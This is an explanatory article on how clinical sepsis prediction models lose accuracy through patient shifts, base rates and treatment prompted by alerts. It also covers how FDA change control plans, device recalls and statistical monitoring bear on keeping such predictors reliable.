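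The new version was generally less accurate than some other recent models were reported to be, although those figures come from different patients. One of those models is Duke Health's Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it in another health system's emergency departments.

Most hospitals have no published check of their own. TechTarget describes a review that found 22 independent studies of Epic's predictors, covering 34 sites, up to August 2025. By then, the new sepsis model alone was running at 731 hospitals.

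### Changes in patients and in practice

A predictor can lose accuracy when hospitals use it on different patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The new version of the model did better where more of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay tends to be more complex and harder to predict.

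Alerts can become less reliable when the disease becomes rarer, even if the predictor responds to each kind of patient exactly as before. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 42 of them and 93 others, so 31% of its alerts are correct. If only 20 have sepsis, it flags 12 of them and 98 others, so 11% are correct.

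Accuracy can also fall when the patients stay the same but the hospital changes how it measures or treats them. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics as a precaution, a patient's score may change although her condition has not. The new version uses nurses' assessments, medication and procedures, which also depend on local practice. If the laboratory became slower, more patients would spend their first hour without a usable score.

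If only the mix of patients has changed, a developer can reweight the old calibration cases, as she can for a margin under a known shift. If the same inputs are now associated with different outcomes, she has to collect new cases.

### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

A predictor also affects the data that people later use to judge it. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two emergency departments in which an alert interrupts the nurse and prompts clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle". If the huddle leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the records show an alert but no sepsis.

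Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless doctors treat them early. A predictor flags 100 patients, including 80 of those who need treatment. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 cases.

| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 | 20 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 | 20 |
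| Share of alerts that appear correct | 80% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that the predictor flagged | 80% | 50% |

The predictor is the same in both columns, but it seems much worse in the second. A hospital that withdrew it for this reason would have 60 more cases of sepsis.

Retraining could do the same harm. The new records show a risk of only 20% for the kind of patient the predictor used to flag. If the developer retrains it on these records and the hospital acts only on risks above 50%, these patients no longer get early treatment, and 80 of them develop sepsis. The pneumonia network made the same error about asthma, but here the predictor's own flags prompted the treatment that lowered the recorded risk.

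The effect can also make a predictor look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient who is ill for another reason, and the false alarm may then count as a correct warning. The team considered a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly when the hospitals introduced the new model, and they had already been using alerts from the old one.

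A hospital can avoid the problem by calculating scores without showing them to anyone. The four health systems could not test both models this way because they depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for a small random group, but some patients would then miss a warning that might save their lives. A hospital that does neither can still count all sepsis cases as well as correct alerts. In the example, sepsis cases fall from 100 to 40, which suggests that the predictor is helping, although other improvements in care could have the same effect.

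### How the FDA handles updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, such as warning doctors of sepsis in adult patients. The intended use is part of what other fields call the validity range. Not every hospital predictor counts as a device. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, one factor the agency considers is how far a professional can independently evaluate the software's output. This factor favours regulating black boxes, because they give doctors less to evaluate.

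An authorised predictor may need retraining as conditions change, but a full review of every update would be slow. The FDA therefore lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
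2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including how the maker will manage data, retrain the model and measure its performance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan, the maker may carry out the changes listed in it without a new submission for each one. The current edition of the FDA's guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance also covers which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

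A plan for a sepsis predictor might allow the maker to retrain it every year on each hospital's recent patients. The protocol could require every new version to catch at least 60% of cases in a test on later patients, with no more false alarms than before. The maker would need a new review to sell the predictor for use on children, unless the plan included that use.

With such a plan, the FDA in effect certifies both the first predictor and the procedure for producing later ones. The test in the protocol has to be sound because regulators won't review each new version before patients depend on it. As in aviation, the maker may also need new test cases after retraining. The protocol should also specify how the maker will account for the effect of alerts on treatment. Otherwise, an update could pass the test by learning to stop giving useful warnings.

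The FDA's guidance on change control plans is final but not binding. In January 2025, the agency published broader draft guidance covering AI-enabled devices from development through use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft in early October 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, it encourages makers to test performance across representative populations and to monitor for decline. The FDA put the final version on a second-priority list for fiscal 2026 (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*) and has now made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

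### What recalls show

In a recall, a maker corrects a device or removes it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined recalls of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive gives the main results:

- The study linked 60 devices, about 6% of the total, to 182 recall events.
- The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function.
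- About 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation.
- Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

Most of the devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route does not require prospective testing on patients. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

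The early recalls suggest that many faults were present from the start and that better testing might have found them. But the 43% figure probably overstates how early faults appear, because a device authorised in 2024 had little time to be recalled late.

The study can't show that missing validation caused the recalls. TechTarget reports that most recalls involved publicly traded companies. These companies may sell to more hospitals, which would give staff more chances to notice a fault. They may also differ from other companies in how much they test. Separating these explanations would require a randomised comparison, but regulators are unlikely to waive testing at random.

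Recalls are also weak evidence of how many devices are inaccurate, because someone has to discover a fault before a maker can recall the device. Researchers needed tens of thousands of hospital records to measure the sepsis model's accuracy. The 94% of devices without a recall may include inaccurate ones that nobody has checked as carefully.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) reports a similar result. Among 903 devices, those with no information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The paper also estimates that incorrect use multiplied the rate of recall by 3.3. The uncertainty range was 0.97 to 10.7, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one.

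### How quickly monitoring can notice a decline

A hospital that monitors a sepsis model has to decide whether to count missed cases or false alarms, and whether to count them per patient or per score. The new Epic model calculates a score every 15 minutes, so one patient may have hundreds. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2 to 4% of individual high scores came within the four hours before sepsis began. A nurse who responds to every high score would find the model much less reliable than the per-patient figure suggests.

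The hospital also has to wait for the true outcomes. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within hours or days, but an error in a five-year cancer risk prediction may take five years to appear. In the meantime, the hospital can track the average score, the share of patients flagged and the number of missing inputs. A sudden change in these may reflect a different mix of patients or a new laboratory method, but these measures can all stay the same while the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

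The hospital also needs enough cases to tell a decline from bad luck. Suppose it counts errors in batches large enough to average 12.5 errors at the normal rate, and investigates if a batch has 19 or more. In each batch, it then has about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the error rate is normal, and about a 90% chance of detecting a doubled error rate.

| Normal error rate | Cases in each batch | Average errors at the normal rate | Average errors if the rate doubles |
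|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,500 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 125,000 | 12.5 | 25 |

The batches must contain the right kind of case. If a predictor normally misses 5% of patients with a disease, the hospital needs 250 patients who have it. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a month, 1% of them with the disease, would take 25 months to collect that many. Twenty such hospitals could pool their data and finish in five or six weeks, but if the predictor got worse at just one of them, the pooled miss rate would hardly change.

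False alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do in the nuclear engineers' search for unsafe regions. With monthly batches, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The hospital can lower that chance by raising the limit above 19 errors, but it will then need larger batches to detect a doubled error rate as reliably.

Monitoring can't replace testing before use when a single error could kill many people. As the last column of the table shows, detecting a doubling of the error rate this way takes about a dozen extra errors, however rare errors normally are. A hospital may accept a dozen extra false alarms, but no aviation regulator would accept a dozen extra crashes to learn that a predictor had become less accurate.

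The FDA is nevertheless considering whether to rely more on monitoring for generative AI, which produces content such as draft medical reports. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use it (FDA, 2026). Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains that testing every kind of input and output may be impractical for these devices. The agency is therefore asking whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for repeated benchmark tests, reviews of sampled outputs by clinicians and checks for declining performance. This would be easier to justify for a draft report that a doctor checks than for a system that acts on its own.

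### Who has to act

Once monitoring shows a decline, someone has to narrow the validity range, change the threshold or withdraw the predictor. In the United States, makers usually start recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one. A hospital can also stop using a predictor if it has another way to monitor its patients.

In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a better version. A certificate could prevent such delays by specifying in advance who checks the error rate, what result requires action and what will replace the predictor in the meantime.

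Narrowing the range also requires knowing where the errors are. If all the extra errors occur among cancer patients, the hospital can stop using the predictor for them and keep it for everyone else. But to notice that errors have doubled among cancer patients alone, it needs a full batch of cases from that group. A single hospital may never collect enough. The maker could combine cases from many hospitals, but only if they sent it the true outcomes. The certificate would therefore have to require hospitals to report outcomes and the maker to analyse them by group.
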